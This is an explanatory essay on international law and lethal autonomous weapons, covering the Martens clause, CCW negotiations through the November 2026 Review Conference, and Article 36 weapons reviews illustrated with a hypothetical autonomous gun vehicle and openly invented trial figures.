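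Older weapons seem to violate this principle too. A gunner who shells a map reference never considers the individuals there, and a landmine explodes without anyone considering the victim. A defender of the argument can reply that the gunner's commander chose that place at that moment, while an autonomous weapon may pick out a person hours later whom no human had in mind. This difference is real but one of degree, and it supports limits on where, for how long and against what such a weapon may operate more clearly than a total ban. Human Rights Watch rejects such limits on the grounds that restricting the weapons to certain locations would neither stop their spread nor protect the dignity of soldiers.

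### The evidence for a public conscience

Human Rights Watch looked at the opinions of the public and of governments to find the public conscience. In a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% opposed the trend towards using fully autonomous weapons, as did 73% of the active-duty military personnel who took part. In a 2015 survey of more than 1,000 people from 54 countries, 56% opposed developing and using them. A 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries also found 56% opposed to their use. In a 2018 survey in Belgium, 60% of respondents wanted their country to support a ban and 23% did not.

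Human Rights Watch gave more weight to experts, reasoning that they had thought about the matter for longer. By June 2018 more than 3,500 scientists had signed an open letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban. In 2017 the founders and heads of 116 AI and robotics companies urged the CCW's member states to act. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian manufacturer, had already refused to build robots that could kill without a human decision. DeepMind, Google's AI research company, advised a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that a ban was the best approach. Google promised in June 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after more than 3,000 employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video.

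Twenty-six governments supported a ban by 2018, and more than 100 wanted some binding instrument. The African Group of states called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" to let machines decide who lives or dies. Almost every state that spoke at the CCW meeting of April 2018 stressed human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch treated this as near-consensus for a ban, reasoning that requiring human control amounts to banning weapons that lack it.

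That inference works only if states mean the same thing by control. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) reports that in 2019 the CCW's parties agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force must be retained. Responsibility is a weaker term than control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that he does not control from minute to minute.

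Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, had set out deeper doubts on the ICRC's blog in 2017, although he was a founding member of a scientists' group that campaigns for a ban. He argued that the relevant public is the whole world, and that nobody has a reliable method for finding out what most of the world thinks. Answers change with the wording of the question. Few people know enough about autonomous weapons for their answers to carry much weight, and opinion can shift quickly, which would leave the content of the law uncertain.

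There is evidence for two of these worries. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to support autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. Google dropped its 2018 promise on weapons in February 2025, and if the promise was evidence of the public conscience, its withdrawal must be too.

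Sparrow was no more confident in experts, who tend to be citizens of the powerful states that develop the weapons and often have ties to the military. The experts in *Heed the Call* are also not a fair sample of informed opinion, but they lean toward a ban, since an open letter calling for one attracts people who want it.

Sparrow proposed looking for the public conscience in the conclusions of an open and inclusive debate, where people have to give reasons that others can accept. He distinguished this from the sum of individual opinions, and he did not claim that such a debate had already condemned autonomous weapons. The CCW talks are probably the closest example, since governments, campaigners and scientists have argued there for more than a decade. Judged by those talks, the public conscience requires that humans stay responsible but does not clearly require a ban. The talks are a poor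 measure, however, because some of the governments taking part have the entrenched interests that Sparrow thought would distort a debate, and any one of them can block its conclusion.

### The American reply of 2015

At a CCW meeting in April 2015, the United States read the Martens clause as narrowly as Britain had in the nuclear weapons case. In a statement quoted by Human Rights Watch, it said the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", let alone one that did not yet exist. But it accepted that humanity and public conscience were "a relevant and important paradigm" for discussing the ethics of automation in war. At the same meeting, Russia called the clause an integral part of customary law. The International Court of Justice had already said much the same, so the statement committed Russia to little.

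The American statement is accurate about past practice, since no international court has held a weapon unlawful under the clause alone. Human Rights Watch partly concedes the point by recommending a treaty, because if the clause already prohibited autonomous weapons, a treaty would only confirm the ban. It asks states to negotiate one in order to remove doubt about the law.

Human Rights Watch also makes a more modest claim, that the clause obliges states to consider humanity and public conscience when they assess a new weapon. The United States had conceded that these considerations were relevant, so the remaining dispute is whether a state must take them into account or merely may. The wording favours the American side, because it places people under the protection of certain principles but does not address how a government should assess a weapon.

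The American point about weapons that do not yet exist is now much weaker. In November 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the Stop Killer Robots coalition, said that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield. This makes a ban more urgent but also harder to get, because states gave up blinding lasers before any army depended on them, whereas some armies already depend on autonomy.

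### Whether existing law is enough

Governments that resist a treaty mostly argue that one is unnecessary. At the Review Conference in November 2026, according to the legal news service Jurist, Russia contended that IHL already governs autonomous technologies. It also cited its earlier paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Some states would rather rely on each country's legal review of its own weapons. Another motive is that states with the technology do not want to limit their use of it.

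Most governments at the conference disagreed, arguing that states had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

The Martens clause adds little if Russia is right that IHL already covers autonomous weapons. If the treaty's supporters are right that the law has a gap, the clause applies, but it does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets or which targets it may attack, so they would still need to negotiate those details.

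Both sides can agree that IHL applies and still disagree about whether it is enough. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows why with two examples. The first is that IHL forbids attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An autonomous weapon aimed at people would have to recognise such soldiers, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using one would not carry a significant risk of violations. The second is a civilian bus that briefly carries troops. The bus is a lawful target while the troops are on board, but it may be back in purely civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

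The ICRC proposes replacing these judgements with flat rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These rules would go further than IHL. A weapon that attacked only armed, fighting soldiers on an empty plain might comply with every existing rule, but the ICRC would still forbid it. So the United States and Russia are right that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, but that does not answer the ICRC's argument that soldiers and machines will too often misapply it.

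The ICRC also expects weapons built to target people to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. This argument is harder to answer with IHL, because policing outside armed conflict falls under human rights law, which allows lethal force only as a last resort.

### The talks from 2013 to 2026

Governments took up the subject in May 2013, when the UN Human Rights Council discussed a report by Heyns that called for a moratorium. Twenty states gave their views. Ecuador invoked the public conscience, and Pakistan wanted a ban modelled on the one for blinding lasers. Russia, later one of the main obstacles to a treaty, urged the Council to pay attention to the "serious implications for societal foundations, including the negating of human life".

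The discussion then moved to the CCW, which had produced the laser protocol. Informal meetings began there in 2014 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The CCW's 2016 review conference replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Any state may take part, and the group adopts its reports by consensus.

For years the group had no clear product to deliver, until the CCW's parties asked it in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This cautious wording let states draft provisions without agreeing that these would ever become a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant since 2018, wanted more. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA),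 he recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that work without human control.

The Netherlands, which chaired the group from 2024, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments. Support for turning it into a treaty grew fairly quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them, about half the membership. There was less urgency at the CCW parties' formal annual meeting in 2025, which was planned for three days but lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

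By July 2026 the group had a substantive draft. It would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects a force cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It would also have required human judgement and control, with specific measures for achieving them, and required states to test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC urged states to keep these provisions. But it objected that the draft did not ban targeting people, and that the chair had removed a provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which was still in the December 2025 text.

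The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed to it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but said it was a good enough foundation for negotiating a treaty.

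### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The report's most basic achievement is an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The international lawyer Aurel Sari analysed the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's account and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contain earlier versions, which show what changed in two years of drafting.

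| Date | How the parts must fit together | What the system must do without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | An "integrated combination" of weapons and technology | Identify "and/or" select a target, and engage it |
| December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" | Identify, select and engage a target |
| September 2026 | A combination "operating together" | Be able to find, choose and attack a target, with "loss of life" as the result |

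The description establishes which weapons the rest of the text covers, a question on which states had disagreed for years, but it does not make those weapons unlawful. In 2018 China proposed counting only weapons that nobody could switch off once they had started, which would have excluded nearly every weapon an army might want to buy. The 2026 wording has no such condition. It is fairly close to the US Defense Department's definition, which may have made it easier for the United States to accept.

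It also seems to leave out software that only advises. UNODA gives the example of a vision system that draws a human operator's attention to an object but cannot act against it. If a person then decides whether to fire, the system has not engaged the target by itself.

But the wording is loose at several points. Sari concentrates on the phrase "operating together". The older term, functional integration, covered only components that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may spot the target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Since the description depends on what a combination can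 do, ordinary sensors and software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon just because they could contribute to an attack. He points out that states might then have to conduct Article 36 reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

The words about loss of life raise a different problem because, read literally, they exclude an autonomous weapon that only maims. A machine that hunted soldiers and permanently blinded them would not fit the description, although Protocol IV would ban it if it used a laser. These words do not appear in the chair's earlier draft as Sari (2026) quotes it in a working paper. The change from "and/or" to "and" also narrows the text. A weapon that chooses one tank from a column that an officer has already identified might have counted in 2024 but might not now.

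The description alone also leaves unclear how much a person must do to intervene. Someone who presses a button to approve each strike clearly intervenes, but the case is harder when a person watches forty weapons on a screen and has ten seconds to stop any of them. Negotiators will have to address that case if the text is to restrain anyone.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the experts' report. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots halfway through the conference, counted the states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Its figure is hard to compare with the "more than 100" that Human Rights Watch gave in 2018, because the older count included the whole Non-Aligned Movement, a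 bloc of mostly developing countries that had issued a joint statement.

The CCW decides by consensus, so 98 states could not outvote the United States and Russia. The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The 128 parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty, but they gave the expert group a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The parties will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

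Switzerland called the new mandate a significant step forward. It goes further than the 2023 mandate because the group now has to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. Stop Killer Robots called it watered down, and the ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Three days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), argued before the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

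The critics are more likely to be right about what happens next. Any state that dislikes the text in 2028 can refuse to make it binding, so the United States and Russia gave up very little by agreeing to draft it. In 1995 one country held up the laser protocol, and domestic pressure reversed its position in eight months. This time at least two major military powers object, and Russia's government has much less to fear from its own legislators and press.

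Supporters of a treaty have more influence in the UN General Assembly, where they need only a majority. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. UN members voted on the subject again in October 2026, a few weeks before the Review Conference. Although these votes are not binding, someone who thinks the Martens clause loosens the test for custom might still cite them. But the 2024 resolution set up further consultations and did not declare the weapons unlawful, so it is weak evidence that states believe the law already bans them.

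The majority could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without the holdouts, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only its members, and the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join.

### What the clause contributed

Ecuador, the African Group and the Holy See used the language of the Martens clause, or something close to it, to oppose autonomous weapons. The clause let governments without large armies or weapons laboratories raise a moral objection in a legal forum. Brazil called it a "keystone" of IHL in 2014.

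The Martens clause also gave supporters of a treaty an argument for negotiating, which even the United States treated as relevant. It is hard to find a state that changed its position because of that argument. By 2026 the drafting had moved on to predictability, testing, human control and types of target. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humanity and the public conscience required a minimum of human control. Its working paper of August 2026 bases its case for a treaty on likely violations of international humanitarian law, human rights law and the risk of proliferation, and does not mention the clause.

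The Martens clause has not functioned as a rule in its own right. The July draft's ban on weapons with unpredictable effects applies the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks, which binds states independently of the clause. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rely more on the principles of humanity, because IHL generally allows armies to attack enemy soldiers. The draft did not contain such a ban, so the ICRC asked for one in August.

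## How a state reviews a new weapon: an autonomous gun vehicle

Some governments would rather rely on each country's legal review of its own weapons than negotiate a treaty on autonomous ones. Parties to Additional Protocol I must already carry out such reviews under Article 36. The article is one sentence long and defines none of its terms, so lawyers and defence ministries have had to work out most of the details.

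Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and attacks targets according to pre-programmed criteria. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. Suppose an army wants this vehicle and its government is a party to the Protocol.

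### From St Petersburg to Article 36

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned only small explosive projectiles, but its parties also declared that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons which needlessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men go beyond that aim. Because this principle could apply to weapons nobody had invented yet, the parties used the last paragraph to reserve the right to reach a new understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition" about future improvements in armament.

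*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), which the ICRC published to help governments set up reviews, calls the Declaration the first international instrument to refer to the legal assessment of emerging military technology. Buchan goes further and treats it as an early version of the duty to review. That seems too generous, because the paragraph does not require anyone to examine new weapons. It also describes a process in which states would judge new weapons together, whereas under Article 36 each state judges its own.

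Some states wanted a collective system in the 1970s too. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) recounts that they proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons while drafting Additional Protocol I. The proposal won little support, and the drafters settled for national reviews. They had some idea that warfare would become more automated, since government experts preparing the negotiations had discussed the "automation of the battlefield" and a shrinking role for the soldier. Sweden and the United States both set up formal reviews in 1974, before the treaty was adopted.

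### Who reviews the vehicle

Article 36 requires the state to review new weapons but lets it choose the reviewer. Lawand thinks the article requires at least a formal procedure, with a standing mechanism for reviewing weapons as they come up. In *Interpretation of Article 36*, Jevglevskaja (2021) finds no legal requirement for a permanent body, but she thinks states that regularly buy or develop weapons need some coherent internal approach to reviewing them. The two views differ little in practice for an army buying autonomous gun vehicles.

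States organise these reviews differently. When Lawand surveyed the published procedures in 2006, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States gave the job to a senior military lawyer who consulted experts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes a team of three lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, who work in a defence think tank outside any single service's chain of command. One lawyer follows a weapon through its development and drafts the review. The procurement team checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer must also sign the review.

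Buchan thinks a commander in the field could in principle carry out the review with help from a legal adviser, but doubts that this would work for complex AI. Even a good military lawyer may not know whether three hundred successful trials of the gun vehicle are enough, or whether the engineers ran them in the right places. Lawand therefore recommends that reviewers have the power to order further tests. US Army rules already required developers to run experiments when the reviewing lawyer asked for them. Without that power, the gun vehicle's reviewer would have to rely on the trials the project team chose to run.

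### Whether it is a new weapon

The machine gun is a weapon, but the reviewer also has to decide whether the cameras, software and vehicle are part of it. Buchan asks whether a component is an integral element of the weapon. In Israel's Iron Dome, an air defence system, he sees one uninterrupted chain from identifying an incoming rocket to intercepting it, so he would review the whole system as a weapon. The same reasoning applies to the gun vehicle because its software determines when the gun fires, and testing the gun alone would not assess that software.

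How an army uses the vehicle may also need a review. Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and Buchan counts attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method. If the army later decided to send forty gun vehicles into an area together, the reviewer would have to consider that tactic, even if each vehicle had already passed review. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its rules might not require a separate review of the tactic.

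A weapon can count as new even if it was invented long ago. A Belgian officer, in remarks reported by the ICRC, said his country reviews every weapon not yet in its own arsenal, and any existing weapon after a modification that changes its function. If the army put its autonomous software on a vehicle that soldiers had driven for twenty years, the vehicle would need a review because the software would change its function.

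There is less agreement about how large a modification must be to require a new review. The UK Ministry of Defence promises one after any change in a system's use or capability. Buchan would require one only after a material change. His example of a change that would not count is making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. New tyres that let the gun vehicle drive faster could well be a material change, though they might look just as trivial, because speed is one of the conditions that made its software unreliable. A reviewer needs to know what the earlier test results depended on to tell which changes are material.

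Lawand and Buchan both think that new international obligations should also lead a state to review an existing weapon again. If the CCW's parties produced a binding protocol on autonomous weapons after 2028, a state that joined it would have to review a gun vehicle again even if it had approved the vehicle years earlier.

### When the review starts, and who repeats it

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. During the study stage there is nothing to test, so the reviewer can only ask what the vehicle is for and which rules might prohibit or restrict it. Development produces prototypes and trial results, so Buchan expects a more intensive review. Before adoption, the reviewer checks that the finished vehicle still matches the one that passed review.

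In Britain, lawyers review a weapon when the Ministry of Defence commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and when the finished equipment enters service. Starting early saves money, because a government that learns of a legal problem after ten years of development has probably wasted most of its investment.

For weapons that troops need urgently, the British procedure lets lawyers do the review orally and write the full advice later. An oral review can settle whether a treaty bans a type of ammunition, but it is a poor way to assess the gun vehicle, because the legal answer depends on trials that take time to run.

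If a second government wants to buy the finished vehicle, Article 36 requires it to do its own review. Lawand says it may not rely on the legal conclusion of the manufacturer or of another state. The UK Ministry of Defence follows this rule even for equipment that an ally has already reviewed, because states have different treaty obligations and interpret shared ones differently. The weather may also differ. Tests in a dry country could produce excellent, accurate results that don't show how the vehicle performs in the rain and mud where the buyer's army trains.

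The buyer does not have to repeat every trial. Lawand recommends getting all the relevant data from the seller before signing the contract, and the buyer can then reach its own conclusion. But the seller may not want to share data that reveal how the software works or where it fails, and a small country has little leverage over a large arms company.

The producing country also has duties. Lawand includes weapons made for export among those a state must review. It is less clear whether this duty applies if a private company builds the vehicle for the open market without government money. Buchan argues that the government "studies" the weapon within the meaning of Article 36 once it examines it for some legal purpose, such as an export licence.

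### The questions in order

Reviewers check the vehicle against all the international law that binds the state. They do not assess whether it is worth its price or would win battles. Lawand and Buchan put the legal questions in roughly the same order, starting with whether Article 36 applies. When it does not, as with a new tactical radio, the British lawyers write a "non-review" and keep it on file.

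The reviewer next checks whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. No treaty in force specifically covers autonomous weapons, but the reviewer still has to check the vehicle's parts. Customary law forbids bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, so the gun must not fire them. If the vehicle measures distances with a laser, the protocol on blinding lasers requires precautions against permanently blinding people.

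If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules. An ordinary machine gun firing ordinary bullets does not cause unnecessary suffering in the legal sense, so the hard question is whether the army can direct the vehicle's fire at military targets alone. Proportionality and precautions are harder to assess in advance because they depend on what a commander knows at the time. Lawand proposes asking whether someone could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations. A reviewer might approve the gun vehicle for use in open country but not in a crowded market.

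Buchan's example leaves out the ICRC's concern about soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A vehicle that never mistook a civilian for a soldier could still shoot these soldiers, so the reviewer would need separate trials in which people in uniform drop their weapons, raise their hands or lie injured on the ground.

Lawyers disagree about how far the review should go beyond IHL. Buchan includes human rights and environmental law, because Article 36 refers to any rule of international law that applies to the state. Jevglevskaja doubts that adding human rights law would give people more protection than IHL already does. She may be right about a battlefield, but the stricter limits of human rights law would apply if the army also planned to use the vehicle to guard a border in peacetime. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) makes a similar point about capabilities that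 armies use outside armed conflict. An approval based on IHL alone would not cover using the vehicle as a peacetime border guard.

Norway also takes account of rules it expects to enter into force soon, and Britain considers likely developments in the law. This is a policy choice, made partly to avoid buying weapons that soon become unlawful. It would be a sensible precaution for the gun vehicle, which mainly targets people, because the ICRC wants the new CCW instrument to ban autonomous weapons that do so.

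### Normal use and misuse

A state has to assess only a weapon's "normal or expected use", a phrase Lawand takes from the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol. It does not have to foresee every possible misuse, because almost any weapon can be used to commit a crime. A soldier who shoots a prisoner with a lawful rifle, for example, does not make the rifle unlawful.

A commander who deliberately sent the gun vehicle to fire on a village would be misusing it, so the reviewer need not assess that case. But the reviewer does need to assess driving it fast in the rain if the army operates in a wet country and wants the vehicle to chase retreating troops. Bad weather and high speed are then part of its normal use, even if the manufacturer designed it for dry roads. Lawand stresses that a weapon's legality depends on how soldiers are expected to use it on the battlefield as well as on its design or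 intended purpose.

Much then depends on who describes the expected use. The project team could write "slow patrols in clear weather" and get an easy approval, even if everyone involved knew that soldiers would drive the vehicle in any weather. Article 36 has no explicit safeguard against this. A careful reviewer would look at training plans, the climate where the army expects to fight and how soldiers used earlier vehicles.

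### What the trials can show

Buchan gives no figures for the vehicle's accuracy, so the numbers in this table are invented. In each trial a civilian appears in front of the vehicle, and an error means the software classifies the civilian as a soldier.

| Conditions (invented data) | Trials | Errors | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed, stable ground, clear weather | 300 | 0 | An error rate below about 1% |
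| High speed, unstable ground, rain | 200 | 40 | An error rate of roughly 15% to 26% |
| Low speed, stable ground, rain | 0 | None recorded | No conclusion |

If the vehicle completes 300 trials without an error, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 error-free trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is even lower. For any reasonably large number n of error-free trials, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small, and e⁻³ is about 0.05.

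At an error rate of 1%, a vehicle that encountered 1,000 civilians during a campaign would on average mistake ten of them for soldiers, and could kill them. To lower the upper limit on the error rate to one in 1,000, the army would need 3,000 trials without an error, and for one in 10,000 it would need 30,000. A single error in the original 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

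The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the engineers filmed ten volunteers thirty times each, the 300 recordings would provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials, because software that recognises a volunteer once will probably do so again. And if all ten were adults walking upright, the engineers would learn little about how the software handles children, or a farmer running with a tool over his shoulder.

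The limit also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. The clear-weather result gives no assurance about rain, even at low speed. Pooling all 500 trials doesn't solve this, because the combined error rate of 8% overstates the rate in the first set of conditions and understates it in the second. Even two settings each for speed, ground and weather make eight combinations, which would take 2,400 trials at 300 per combination. Armies may be tempted to skip some combinations, but the reviewer would then have no basis for approving the vehicle in those conditions.

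No treaty sets a maximum error rate, and statistics cannot determine what the limit should be. A soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has not necessarily broken the law, so it would be strange to demand perfection from a machine. A state could compare the vehicle with soldiers facing the same scenes, but its army would then need good data on how often its own soldiers make mistakes.

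### Approve, restrict or reject

The reviewer can approve the vehicle, approve it with conditions or reject it. If the vehicle's normal use includes driving in rain, the invented figures rule out unconditional approval, because at high speed on rough ground it would mistake about one civilian in five for a soldier.

Outright rejection would also be hard to justify if the army has a realistic use for a slow vehicle in clear weather. Unlike poison, which is unlawful in all circumstances, the gun vehicle poses a problem that depends on where and how the army uses it. The case for rejection is stronger if the army cannot confine the vehicle to conditions in which it works, or cannot predict what it will do. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) concludes that using an autonomous weapon would most likely be unlawful if nobody could sufficiently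 foresee its behaviour and effects.

The state's remaining option is to approve the vehicle with conditions. Buchan would give commanders a checklist to ensure that they deploy it only where it can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Lawand would put such restrictions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, so that they bind the soldiers who use the weapon. But a checklist works only if someone follows it, and a commander may be unable to. For example, a commander might send the vehicle out on a clear morning, then lose radio contact before a storm comes in.

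Changing the vehicle may be safer. Lawand notes that a reviewer may withhold approval until the developer has modified a weapon. Sweden's rules told its reviewers to urge design changes, alternative projects or limits on use when a weapon did not meet legal requirements. The developer could add a device that locks the gun above a certain speed or when a sensor detects rain. The reviewer would then have to see tests of the lock as well.

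Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon is lawful, but does not expressly require it to act on the result. The duty not to use an unlawful weapon comes from the rules that make it unlawful. Lawand argues that a government should halt the purchase of a prohibited weapon as a matter of law. Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, likewise think that a finding of unlawfulness should override any advice in favour of using a weapon. If the review finds the vehicle lawful, the government may still reject it on ethical or political grounds.

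### Whether the review must apply the Martens clause

Even if a later version of the vehicle passed every test in all weathers and recognised surrendering soldiers, some people would still object to a machine deciding to kill. Whether the reviewer may consider that objection depends on the Martens clause.

Lawand includes the Martens clause as the last step of the review. If no relevant treaty or customary rule exists, she would have the reviewer test the weapon against humanity and public conscience, and a weapon that violated either would be contrary to the clause. Buchan disagrees because he thinks state practice does not support treating the clause as a freestanding obligation. He cites the British position in the nuclear weapons case, the American statement of 2015 and the *Kupreškić* judgment. He thinks the clause helps lawyers interpret IHL but does not fill gaps in it.

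Buchan has the stronger legal argument, given how little courts have done with the clause. But the practical difference is smaller than it looks. Lawand's last step applies only when no other rule does, and the general rules of IHL apply to every weapon. The rule of distinction plainly covers the gun vehicle, so a reviewer who followed her steps strictly in order might never reach public conscience. Under Buchan's reading, the reviewer could still use the clause to choose the more protective answer if it were unclear how certain it must be that a person is a soldier before the vehicle fires.

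The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, argues that autonomous weapons raise ethical and political issues too broad for national reviews, and that handing such decisions to weapons reviewers would be inappropriate. This is persuasive, and it counts against Lawand's last step. A military lawyer can read trial results and treaties, but has no special ability to find out what the world's conscience requires, and works for the government that wants the weapon.

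### How many states review their weapons

Few governments appear to review new weapons at all. In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine states that did. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* put the number at fewer than 20 in 2019, and Buchan was still using that estimate in 2026. Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* gives a somewhat higher count, of at least 20 states that have a review process or have officially confirmed one.

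Her twenty countries include the nine on the ICRC's list: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. She interviewed review authorities in Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. Argentina, Denmark and Mexico indicated in talks on unexploded munitions that they respect Article 36, and Finland, Italy and Russia said something similar in the talks on autonomous weapons. Israel presented its approach in 2016. The evidence is uneven, because a diplomat's assurance that a country complies is weaker evidence than a published procedure or an interview with the people who conduct the reviews.

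The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol. Of the 174 states that were parties when Jevglevskaja counted, only eighteen, or about one in ten, are on her list. The share of new weapons that get reviewed may be much larger, because several of the eighteen are among the world's largest arms producers. Some other states may also review weapons without telling anyone. But Jevglevskaja notes that many others possibly rely on someone else's reviews, which a state buying a weapon is not allowed to do.

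India has been sceptical of weapons reviews in general, and China and Brazil have doubted their value for autonomous weapons. At a CCW meeting in 2016, some delegations saw limited value in national reviews without common international standards. Two honest reviewers of the gun vehicle could read the same trial results and disagree about whether a 1% error rate was acceptable, and Article 36 does not appoint anyone to settle the disagreement.

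### States outside the Protocol

If Article 36 reflected customary law, it would also bind the United States and Israel. Those who think it does point to the treaty's very large number of parties. But when nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside to show that states would follow the rule without the treaty, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox. The conduct of those few therefore carries particular weight.

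The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and its navy's rules have forbidden buying or fielding any weapon without a legal review. But it has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls legal review the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but points out that Article 36 does not bind it. The case for a customary rule is weak because reviews are limited even among the parties, and the two non-parties known to review weapons do not accept a legal duty under the article.

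Another argument relies on Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect IHL and to ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state which fields a military AI system without checking whether it can use the system lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. The ICRC and Buchan also derive a duty to review from this article. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on Additional Protocol I. But Buchan thinks this duty is narrower than the Protocol's, since it requires a review only before the state fields the weapon, and only for compliance with IHL. A state outside the Protocol could then put off the review until it had finished developing the gun vehicle, by which time it would have spent the money and would have a strong reason to want a favourable answer.

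### What governments publish

Governments usually keep the reviews secret because they describe what a weapon can and cannot do. An enemy could exploit the fact that the gun vehicle fails in the rain. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a review was rigorous, or whether it happened at all. Lawand concludes that a state has no obligation to publish its findings, although parties to the Protocol must tell one another about their procedures.

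Some countries have allowed more access. Lawand reports that most American reviews were unclassified and available under the Freedom of Information Act, which Human Rights Watch used to obtain the Army's laser review in 1995. Sweden's reviews were covered by its press freedom law. Both laws have exceptions for national security, which would probably cover the most interesting parts of an autonomous weapon's review.

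Review procedures are easier to find. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries, based on answers from their authorities. Britain's 2016 document sets out who reviews weapons, at what stages and with how many signatures. It also describes a 2015 forum where fourteen states compared their methods.

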